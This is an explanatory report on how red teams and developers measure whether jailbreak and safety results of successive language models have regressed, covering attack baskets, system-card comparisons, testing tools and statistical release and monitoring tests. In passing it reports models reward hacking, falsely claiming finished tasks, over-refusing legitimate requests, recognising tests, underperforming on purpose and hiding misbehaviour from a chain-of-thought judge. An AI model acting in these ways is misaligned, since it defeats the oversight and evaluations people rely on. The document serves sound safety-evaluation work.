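A measure of general capability can't replace a safety scale either. In Federiakin's analysis of the first Hugging Face leaderboard, a single ability factor explained more than 80% of the variation in four of the six tests, but only about 43% in TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. The suite in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers truthfulness and excessive refusal as well as harmful compliance.

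### A price index for attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a changing basket of tasks, modeled on a consumer price index, which would keep the attacks relevant. Their proposal covers what goes into the basket but doesn't include a formula for comparing one basket with the next.

Statistical agencies can link two baskets by pricing both in the same period. A red team could similarly run one model on both the old and the new attacks:

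| | Old basket | New basket |
|---|---|---|
| February model | 12% | |
| March model | 13% | 18% |
| April model | | 19% |

The team should compare models only within the same basket of attacks. The log-odds rise by 0.09 from February to March and by 0.07 from March to April. The models have therefore become slightly weaker, by 0.16 in total, although the published rate would have risen from 12% to 19%. Without the March model's results on both baskets, the team couldn't separate the change in the models from the change in the attacks.

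Errors accumulate as the chain gets longer. If each monthly link has a standard error of 0.15 and the errors are independent, a chain of 12 links has a standard error of 0.52, which is larger than the whole shift in the monthly example. Keeping a few anchors or reference models all year would let the team check the chain with a direct comparison.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also consider letting AI agents update the basket by finding new vulnerabilities for other agents to work on. They warn that the tasks could become biased if the agent that writes them has the same blind spots as the agent under test. Such a basket wouldn't be equally hard for all models, so linking it would be less reliable.

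### Subtracting a baseline

MLCommons' Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, makes a different adjustment. Maple and colleagues chose 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard, and sent them to eight open-weight models. They also disguised the requests with 12 known jailbreak methods, one of which they later left out of the results because the automated judge couldn't handle it. For each model, they calculated

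Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack.

Across all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap shows how much the attacks added to what a model would have done anyway. For violent crimes, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so nearly all the failures under attack came from the disguises. (The 1.56% is only three responses out of 192, so it is a rough figure.)

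Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether these models recognized the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave disguised responses that the judge misread. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the other five must have averaged roughly zero. No single value for attack strength could therefore describe these attacks, which were strong against some models and ineffective or counterproductive against others.

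Subtracting the baseline does not remove a change in attack strength. The plain requests contain no attack, so a stronger generator leaves the baseline where it was and raises only the rate under attack. Suppose the monthly team adopted the Resilience Gap:

| | Unsafe on plain requests | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| This month, same model, stronger attacks | 4% | 18% | 14 points |
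| This month, weaker model, same attacks | 10% | 18% | 8 points |

The gap widens by the full 6 points when only the attacks have changed. In the last row, the model has become less safe on both kinds of request, but the gap hasn't changed. A team that tracked only the gap would raise a false alarm in the first case and miss a regression in the second. The baseline is still useful as a separate figure, because stronger jailbreaks can't raise it.

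Subtraction wouldn't cancel the judge's errors either, unless they were equally common on plain and disguised requests. But Maple and colleagues found that responses to jailbreaks were much harder to judge.

The average gap was 19.8 points in v0.5, an earlier version of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues caution that the drop to 7.57 is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

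The benchmark's grades are a better starting point for comparisons over time, because they are based on the ratio of each model's unsafe rate to a reference model's. In the monthly example, with both rates measured on the same batch, the ratio would be 12/10, or 1.2, last month and 18/16, or about 1.1, this month, which correctly shows no regression. However, any ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns the grade "Good", so a model could become more than twice as unsafe relative to the reference without losing its grade. The reference is also one of the smaller models, which the attacks affected most, so its results may be a poor guide to how much more effective a new set of attacks is against a larger one.

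## What do laboratories and testing tools do now?

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it got better results on evaluations that somebody designed. AI developers publish such results with each release, in system cards or model cards. The cards usually give results for the new model and a few older ones on the current version of each test, but not for the new model on the old version. Readers can therefore look for a regression within one card but generally can't compare scores across cards.

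### Earlier models on the current test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a regression of this kind. The two are the same model with different safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic sent it plain harmful requests in seven languages, along with benign requests on sensitive subjects, and published the results beside those of four earlier models:

| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, consumer website | Benign requests refused, no system prompt |
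|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 0.59% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 0.01% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | not available there | 0.03% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than all four. Its gap to Opus 5, the previous release, is 1.67 points. It is unclear from the table's caption whether the margins are standard errors or 95% intervals. The gap is 2.2 standard errors in the first case and 4.4 in the second, so chance is an unlikely explanation either way.

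A change in the test is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the older models' figures are for the current version of the test. Anthropic's updates to the test between June and September had almost no net effect on Sonnet 5, which scored 96.65% in its own system card in June and 96.67% in September.

When users can run a model with or without extended thinking, Anthropic combines the results from both settings. Fable 5.1 runs only with thinking on, so a gap between it and a model that offers both settings could come partly from the difference in settings.

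Most of the gap to Opus 5 comes from requests about illegal substances. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details while trying to reduce harm. In one case, it wouldn't name a drug dose but described how to inject the drug more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. The gap is a regression under Anthropic's success criterion, but someone who approves of harm-reduction advice might not count all of it as one.

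There is good evidence that Fable 5.1 regressed for developers who use it without a system prompt, but on the consumer website it is about level with Fable 5 and better than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page refers to a separate system card for that newer model, so these figures don't describe the company's latest release.

### Which predecessor, and which behavior

The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 showed a "slight regression" from Opus 5 on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, a broad test for misaligned behavior, but did better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Whether the model became less safe depends on whether a reader compares it with Opus 5, the most recent earlier release, or Mythos 5, the previous model of the same class.

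The overall audit result also combines changes in opposite directions. Compared with Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily and more often accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify. But it is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely report that it has finished a task. For a team worried about adversarial users, the first two findings matter more than the overall result.

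Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports mixed results. Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but became slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefills, in which a user writes the beginning of the model's response. In cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. A team that tracked only malicious requests would have seen only the improvement.

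### When a card reports no clear change

Some tests are too small to show whether a model regressed. In multi-turn conversations about child safety, Anthropic judged Fable 5.1's behavior appropriate 84% of the time (± 6) without a system prompt, compared with 89% (± 5) for Mythos 5. The difference is within the margin of error, as Anthropic says, but if the margins are 95% intervals, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 3.

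All four earlier models scored higher than Fable 5.1 on this test, at 86% to 89%. Each gap is measured against the same set of Fable 5.1 conversations, and one unlucky set would produce all four, so they should not be counted as four separate pieces of evidence.

Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts from the multi-turn tests, because transcripts can reveal changes that the rates are too noisy to show. They found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more willing than Mythos 5 to go along with a harmful request when the user presented it as, for example, an academic exercise. These observations suggest what to test next, but they don't show how often these problems occur.

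OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in performance on hateful content in tests that combine text and images, which it describes as not statistically significant. The model may still have become less safe, and a reader would need the confidence interval for the difference to know how large the decline could be.

In the earlier GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI examined the errors behind an apparent regression instead of only testing its statistical significance. GPT-5.2 Instant had done worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on prompts adapted from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, and OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader. It also reported that GPT-5.2 Instant still did better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant, but it took the older model's score from a previous document. That comparison is weaker because the test may have changed in the meantime.

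OpenAI had also removed the StrongREJECT prompts that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. If a later model began to fail on those prompts, the filtered test would not detect the regression.

Google publishes changes from the previous model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a change of −0.33% from Gemini 3 Pro on image-to-text safety. Google warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A change is also hard to interpret without the underlying violation rate, because a third of a percentage point is a lot if a model breaks the rules 0.5% of the time and very little if it does so 20% of the time.

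Google's staff also review losses by hand, which can remove the automated judge's false alarms but can't recover violations that it missed.

### Tests built from older models' failures

OpenAI's card for Astra compares the model, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the card's tests tend to make the newer model look better. One set, the Production Benchmarks, uses difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models were handling badly, because its older tests had become relatively saturated. Cases chosen this way favor a new model with different weaknesses.

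OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has the same bias. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, were instructed to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. Every model receives the same prompts, but OpenAI expects GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower because the prompts were meant to break models like them. The card gives 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates, but these don't account for the bias, so they can be narrow even if the comparison is unfair.

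In a separate account of preparing Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. A gap that large probably includes a real improvement. But if OpenAI built those tests in the same way, the gap overstates how much harder Astra would be to jailbreak for an attacker starting from scratch.

OpenAI takes half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from an attacker that it didn't use to produce training data. If Astra did much better on the other half, that would probably be because it had learned to recognize a familiar attacker's style. This precaution doesn't remove the bias against the older models, because both halves consist of attacks on them.

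OpenAI replays jailbreaks from previous testing periods to check that earlier fixes still work, and it runs new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers. Results from the new rounds can be compared only between models tested against the same attackers.

### Attackers that respond to the model

For its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI uses attackers that respond to each model's answers. It counts a model as successful at *n* attempts only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them, and plots the result against *n*. Astra did better than the earlier models. This is better evidence of improvement than results on the fixed set, because the attackers can adapt to Astra as well as to its predecessors. OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained with.

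The evidence on prompt injection is more mixed. In OpenAI's automated tests of instructions planted in outside material, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. But OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker using the GPT-Red approach and also ran this test with GPT-Red, so Astra may be especially good at resisting attacks of that kind.

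An outside test showed a smaller improvement. Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks that people had submitted to its competitions by April 2026. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a reduction by a factor of about three. The rates measure different things, so the factors of 18 and three aren't strictly comparable. Still, a smaller gain against unfamiliar attackers is what one would expect if Astra had partly adapted to GPT-Red. (OpenAI describes the Astra version in this test as "safeguards-enabled" and doesn't describe Sol's safeguards, which leaves another possible difference.)

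In the 400-call adaptive test that it had rerun on three earlier models, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5.

Anthropic's outside testers kept the tasks fixed but let the attacks change. Trajectory Labs, which found the route around Fable 5.1's safeguards described earlier, used the same tasks Anthropic had reported for Opus 5 and Fable 5. So did 10a Labs, another contractor, which sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Using the same tasks removes one source of variation, but testers may get better at them with practice, and two models that both resist nearly every attack could still differ in safety.

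Gray Swan also attacked Fable 5.1 with Shade, using 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries (requests with both legitimate and harmful uses). Shade got useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. The Wilson interval for the harmful queries extends to 3.7%. Without an earlier model's results on the same queries, these results can't show whether Fable 5.1 is more or less resistant to Shade than that model.

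### Changes in what the judge can see

In its largest comparison, which didn't use attacks, OpenAI simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company and labeled the results for misaligned behavior. On a matched set of tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehavior than Sol. Differences in the tasks are unlikely to explain the drop, because the tasks were matched and came from real work.

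However, the judge is a possible explanation. It looked for misalignment in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. According to the same card, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so the judge may miss more of Astra's misbehavior. If the judge's true positive rate had halved, the number of correct flags would also have halved with no change in behavior.

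Such a large effect seems unlikely, because OpenAI found the evasion mostly in tests that instructed the model to avoid detection. Astra also did better in several tests of its actions. For example, it caused unintended outcomes in 3.4% of simulated workplace tasks, compared with 18.8% for Sol, when neither model was told when to ask for confirmation. But the 53% isn't a precise measure of how much safer Astra is.

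A model can also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behavior. If the effects grow, a new model could score better without being safer in real use, and automatically generated attacks would be a poor test if models could easily recognize them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

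### Replacing a test without losing the link

The Fable 5.1 card includes a new multi-turn test of influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens that spread propaganda. It replaces a narrower test of fake accounts and coordinated posting. The new test includes harmful work that looks like ordinary tasks, such as debugging code or editing copy, and its updated criteria count partial help toward a harmful result as harmful. Either change could lower a model's score, so results on the new test are comparable only with each other.

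Anthropic generates ten conversations from each of the test's 16 scenarios. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.4, the 160 conversations would give about as much information as 35 independent ones. Small differences in scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that the models really differ.

In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance. Anthropic had revised the tracking and surveillance test for Sonnet 5, but the card gives results for both Mythos models, so the revision doesn't explain the difference.

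OpenAI provided a better link between versions when it changed some of its alignment tests shortly after Astra's release. On September 22, it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card. It also published Astra's results on the updated tests. Astra now has scores on both versions, like the March model in the price-index example. Comparing those scores can show how much harder or easier the update made the tests for Astra.

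OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had run the original evaluation with a wrong setting. The model itself hadn't changed. HealthBench isn't a jailbreak test, but the same mistake in a monthly red-teaming run could look like a safety regression or hide one.

### Replay and regeneration in testing tools

Teams that use commercial or open-source tools have to decide for themselves what to hold fixed. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* sensibly recommends replaying the existing attacks every day and generating new ones weekly or monthly. It also recommends keeping the test configuration under version control and always testing the same environment.

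Contrary to this advice, the sample daily job on the same page calls the command that generates and evaluates attacks instead of the one that replays them. The job starts on a fresh machine each day, so it will probably generate a new batch every time unless the team has saved the old tests with its code. It then reports a "security regression" whenever the attack success rate is above 15%.

A fixed threshold doesn't measure change. A model whose rate rises from 2% to 14% would pass, while one that has stayed at 16% for a year would fail with a regression warning every day. The threshold is useful as a limit on acceptable risk, but detecting regressions also requires comparing the model with its earlier version.

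With small batches, the threshold also produces many false alarms. Promptfoo's sample configuration asks for ten tests in each of six categories. Suppose the score rests on 60 independent results and the true rate stays at 12%. A new batch would exceed 15% about 18% of the time, which is more than once a week. If the true rate rose to 18%, the job would still pass about a third of the time. (The tool also produces disguised versions of the tests, but these share goals with the originals, so they add less information than their number suggests.)

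Promptfoo's guide to interpreting results is reliable only for replayed attacks. It lists a weaker model, a disabled guardrail and a changed system prompt as likely causes of a rising attack success rate, but omits stronger attacks and a changed judge. Someone who used this list with the sample daily job would look for the cause only in the target.

Results can change even when the same prompts are replayed. Promptfoo suggests adding custom tests for particular behaviors and describes their pass-or-fail results as deterministic. In its example, two of the four tests check for exact words, but the other two use a language model to grade the response. The results of those two could change if the grading model changed, and the results of all four could change between runs because the target's answers vary.

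PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for red teaming, leaves more of these choices to the user. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent is also built on it. A team chooses its own targets, attack methods and scorers, and PyRIT can store the prompts, responses and scores in a database. The team can use those records to replay attacks or rescore old responses with a frozen judge. But using PyRIT in both months doesn't by itself make the team's two rates comparable, because the team could have changed the targets, attack methods or scorers.

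### Gray Swan's public tracker

An outside tester can run many developers' models through the same tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it runs each new release on them. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards resist jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Each covers 54 models, so a reader may be able to find results for a model and its predecessor on the same test.

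In November, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards on chemical weapons in GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance in Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances were 2.9% and 6.2%. The tracker's front page shows these rates without confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell how large a difference between two versions must be to be meaningful. The rates also cover only single attempts, not persistent attackers.

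Some benchmarks also change. Gray Swan, for example, lists results for version 2.0 of its indirect prompt injection test. Two models' results are comparable only if they come from the same version. The measurement dates also matter, because a developer may have changed its safeguards between them.

Gray Swan collects new attacks through public competitions, in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In a competition that ran from November 16 to 27, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The models faced the same pool of attackers in the same period, so results within a competition are far more comparable than results from different ones. A later competition might attract more skilled attackers or set different goals. Even within one competition, people choose where to spend their effort,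 and the most skilled may concentrate on the models that are hardest to break.

The tracker's best-known result so far concerns reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. No attacker is involved, but the scores raise the same statistical problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. A model's score is the average across the scenarios, so a model that began to cheat every time in just one of them would score 4 points worse. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, a difference too small to rank them by. The gap between Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) is much larger, but a reader would still want to know whether it comes from many scenarios or only three.

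## How should a continuous evaluation be run, and would it catch a real regression?

A team that writes new attacks every month can combine the checks described so far into one routine. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a persistent regression set and a fresh set with a different mix of requests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the persistent set whenever the model, the prompt templates or the documents behind the system change. Red teaming needs more than these two sets, because the attacks and the judge can change too.

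For each new version of the model, the team could do the following:

1. Write down the threat model, the counting rule, the number of attempts at each goal and the largest acceptable rise in the attack success rate.
2. Run the old and new models on a private core of a few hundred fixed prompts, including harmless ones that resemble attacks.
3. Replay an archive of earlier attacks on both models, several times each. The archive should include attacks that failed.
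4. Run the generator several times and give every fresh batch to both models. If the attacks adapt to the target, run the same search separately against each model. If the generator has changed since last month, also make a batch with the previous version.
5. Run two or three unchanged reference models on the core and the fresh batches, so that the results can still be linked when the old model is no longer available.
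6. Score every response with both a frozen judge and the current judge. Have people label a random sample without knowing which model wrote each response.

Developers can use failures from the archive and the fresh batches to improve the model, but the core should stay out of their hands.

### What to record and when to replace prompts

A success rate is hard to use later without a record of how the team produced it. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a pipeline for auditing generative AI, varied the judge, the scoring rule and the way the test elicited unsafe behavior, while keeping the rest of the design fixed. On responses to people in crisis, the reported rates for the worst way of eliciting the behavior and for a natural mixture differed by more than 30 percentage points.

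The team should therefore store:

- the target's exact version, system prompt, tools, safeguards, and reasoning and sampling settings, with the date
- the generator's version, instructions, starting examples, saved strategies and random seeds, and any attacks it refused or failed to write
- every attempt in order, with its goal, its batch, the full conversation and any technical errors
- the judge's version, rubric, threshold and raw score for each response, and any human label

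The team should retire a core prompt if it has leaked, if the information it asks for is no longer dangerous, or if people can't agree on how to judge the responses. To help detect leaks, Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend canaries, unique strings hidden in the test data. If a model can reproduce one, it has probably seen the data.

A prompt shouldn't leave the core just because the current model handles it safely. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change between versions, because they make the evaluation longer without helping to detect a decline. They cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions. But they were looking for small losses from making models cheaper to run. A safety team should keep some easy prompts to catch severe regressions.

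The team could replace perhaps a tenth of the core prompts every quarter, after running the outgoing and incoming prompts on the same models to link their scores.

### Reading the results together

Each likely cause of a higher success rate tends to leave a different pattern across the parts of the routine:

| Result | Most likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Every model does worse on the fresh batches but not on the core | Stronger attacks | Compare with a batch from the previous generator |
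| Only the new model does worse, on both the core and the fresh batches | Safety regression | Have people label the new failures |
| The new model matches the old one on the core and archive but does worse on the fresh batches | Tuning to the old prompts, or a weakness to a new kind of attack | Run both models on new prompts from the previous generator |
| The new model does worse only on the archive | An earlier repair has come undone | Repeat the failed prompts on both models |
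| Every model does worse on the core, including the unchanged references | A changed judge, counting rule or setting | Rescore stored responses with the frozen judge |
| The rate rises with the current judge but not with the frozen one | A changed judge | Compare both judges with human labels |
| The new model resists more attacks but also refuses more harmless prompts | Broader refusals | Test harmless requests in the same style as the attacks |
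| The new model matches the old one after one attempt but does worse after 100 | A weakness to persistent attackers | Plot success against the number of attempts |

Several causes can act in the same month. If the reference models and the old model do 5 points worse on the fresh batches and the new model does 8 points worse, the attacks probably became stronger and the new model weaker. Even when only the new model does worse everywhere, the judge may be misreading its style, so the next step is to get human labels.

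An unchanged success rate can also hide changes in individual outcomes. If ten prompts out of 500 go from safe to unsafe and ten others go the other way, the rate stays the same. *RADE* suggests tracking the share of requests whose outcome changes under the new version, which would be 4% here. The team can use the changed outcomes to choose which responses to read, though a high share isn't a failure in itself.

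### Deciding whether to release

Suppose 10 of 200 attacks succeed against the old model (5%) and 16 of 200 against the new one (8%). The rise isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a regression, because the data are also compatible with a true rise of 7 points.

If teams can release any model that shows no significant rise, testing less also makes release easier. If the old model's true rate is 5% and the new model's is 7%, a one-sided test at the 5% level will miss the regression about 73% of the time with 300 attacks per model, and 26% of the time with 1,470.

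A release test should therefore be a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the new model is not worse by more than a chosen margin. The team releases the new model only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the rise is below the margin. Suppose both models really have a 5% success rate, the margin is 2 points, and the team wants an 80% chance of passing the new model. The number of independent attacks needed per model is

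*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.02² ≈ 1,470.

The 1.645 limits the risk of passing a model that is 2 points worse to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of passing one that is no worse. With this many attacks, the new model passes if its measured rate is no more than about 0.7 points above the old model's.

Running both models on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, to about 620 if the models' results differ on 4% of them. A new model that is really 1 point worse is still within the margin, but it would need about 6,400 separate attacks per model to have the same chance of passing. Attacks that share a goal or a batch carry less information than independent ones, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for such grouped data.

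In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated both release rules for a model that had to stay within a set tolerance in each of 32 categories but was slightly beyond it in one. The rule that released any model without detected harm released this one in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority test. That gap depends partly on how small the violation was. In another of their examples, a model's score dropped by 0.20 when the tolerance was 0.05, and the standard error was 0.10. The first rule would still release that model 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1%.

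The usual correction for testing many categories makes the first rule worse, because it requires stronger evidence of harm in each one. A non-inferiority test needs no such correction if the model has to pass in every category. But a safe model then has more chances to fail, so each category needs enough data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on recognizing handwritten digits, the test never approved an upgrade, because there was too little data to certify one.

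The team should also choose one candidate before the release test. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data and accepted any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates lowered this to 3.0%. If a candidate fails and the developers repair it, the repaired version needs new test data.

Zhang and colleagues keep the old model in service whenever the new one fails. That is sensible if the old model is still adequate, but it may also have proved dangerously weak against the fresh attacks. A non-inferiority test only compares the two models, so the team also needs an absolute limit on acceptable risk.

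A margin of 2 points is far too loose for help with the most dangerous requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test with no failures can show about rare harms. After 520 prompts without a failure, the odds that the true failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only about a quarter. Cutting those odds tenfold would take about 4,600 prompts without a failure. For such harms, a team will usually learn more from skilled attackers than from a longer list of ordinary prompts.

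### Checking every night

Many teams also test between releases, because a company that hosts a model can change it without notice. But even if nothing has changed, thirty independent nightly tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of raising at least one false alarm.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a problem of detecting when a process changed. The team measures how a score normally behaves, then chooses an alarm rule that balances false alarms against delay. A common choice is the CUSUM control chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 and factories use to monitor quality. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which adapts the chart to machine learning, gives the usual formula:

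*U*ᵢ = max(0, *U*ᵢ₋₁ + *X*ᵢ − μ₀ − *K*).

*X*ᵢ is tonight's score, μ₀ is the normal average and *K* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when the running total *U* passes a threshold *H*.

Suppose the core normally has a success rate of 12%, with a standard deviation of 2 points from night to night, and the team sets *K* to 1 point and *H* to 10 points. If the rate rises to 15%, the total grows by about 2 points a night and the alarm sounds after about six nights. If nothing changes and the nightly scores are independent and roughly normal, a false alarm occurs about once in 940 nights.

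These settings depend on how much the system's results vary between runs. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 planted declines in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A team should set its thresholds using repeated runs of its own unchanged model.

The team could also use a sequential test, which stays valid however often they check the results. One version works like a series of bets. Suppose two models run on the same 500 prompts in random order, and the team starts with a stake of 1. They multiply the stake by 1.5 whenever only the new model fails, and by 0.5 whenever only the old model fails. If the models are equally likely to fail and the prompts are independent, the stake stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. In the earlier example, only the new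 model failed on 50 prompts and only the old model failed on 20. The stake would typically reach 20 about halfway through the 500 prompts, and the team could stop there.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) uses betting tests to monitor AI products and tries to tell a decline in the product from a change in the judge. The current judge scores new responses as they arrive and, after every five, rescores one item from a fixed set of 200 that people have labeled. Because the fixed set doesn't change, a shift in its scores must come from the judge.

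Li compared three methods for monitoring the fixed set on one dataset. One of them, Page-Hinkley, is mathematically equivalent to CUSUM. The real change was a switch from one Gemini judge model to another.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test repeated after every result | 75% | 73% |
| Page-Hinkley, calibrated on unchanged data | 8% | 8% |
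| Betting test | 3% | 97% |

The method for finding the cause was less reliable. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The product had also declined in half of those runs, but the system reports only the judge when both alarms go off close together. With a smaller fixed set that the judge rescored less often, the system wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the product. A red team using this method should therefore rescore its stored responses after a judge alarm before ruling out a regression.

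Prompts from one batch aren't independent, so a sequential test should change its stake once per batch, using methods such as those in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026). When new prompts enter the test, *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) recommends discarding the accumulated evidence and starting again, which makes regressions harder to detect for a while. If an attacker chooses each prompt in response to earlier results, the test can't estimate an average success rate, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. The nightly test should therefore use the fixed core, not the adaptive search.

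A team that releases a model every month also accumulates errors across releases. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) compares each update with its predecessor and divides one error allowance among all future updates. The method certifies an update as safe within a tolerance, reports a regression, or keeps collecting data. A red team can use the same design, but the method's guarantee doesn't cover open-ended responses scored by a judge.

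### Planting a regression

The team can test whether the routine would catch a regression by planting one. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom this way. For each of ten unusual behaviors, they gave a Claude model a system prompt telling it to show that behavior. Bloom then generated 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and the researchers repeated this three times. The models that ran and judged the conversations couldn't see the added system prompt.

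Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, but the transcripts showed that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no real difference to detect.

This is good evidence that Bloom can detect large changes. But the system prompts told the model to show the behaviors, using the same descriptions that Bloom used to design its tests. A real regression may be much smaller and affect only a few kinds of request. If the failure rate rose from 5% to 7%, a comparison of 150 conversations with each model would detect the increase less than a fifth of the time. *AuditBench* (2026) offers a harder test, with many hidden behaviors trained into models in several ways.

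A team can simulate a small regression of known size by sending some prompts to a weakened copy of its model that users can't access. Suppose the ordinary model fails on 5% of prompts and the weakened copy on 45%. Sending a random 5% of prompts to the weakened copy raises the overall failure rate from 5% to 7%. To imitate a regression in one kind of harm, the team could send the weakened copy only prompts about that harm.

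The analysts shouldn't know which runs contain a planted regression. Other runs should contain a harder batch of prompts, a different judge or no change, so that the analysts can also count false alarms and wrong diagnoses. Twenty planted regressions allow only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the analysts detect 16, the 95% interval is 58% to 92%.

Kübler and colleagues ran both kinds of check on a paired test for accuracy declines. The test flagged models damaged by processing that uses less compute, but not models with changes that provably preserve their behavior. It could detect a drop as small as 0.3%. If two versions' results differ on 2% of questions, though, a test needs about 13,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point drop.

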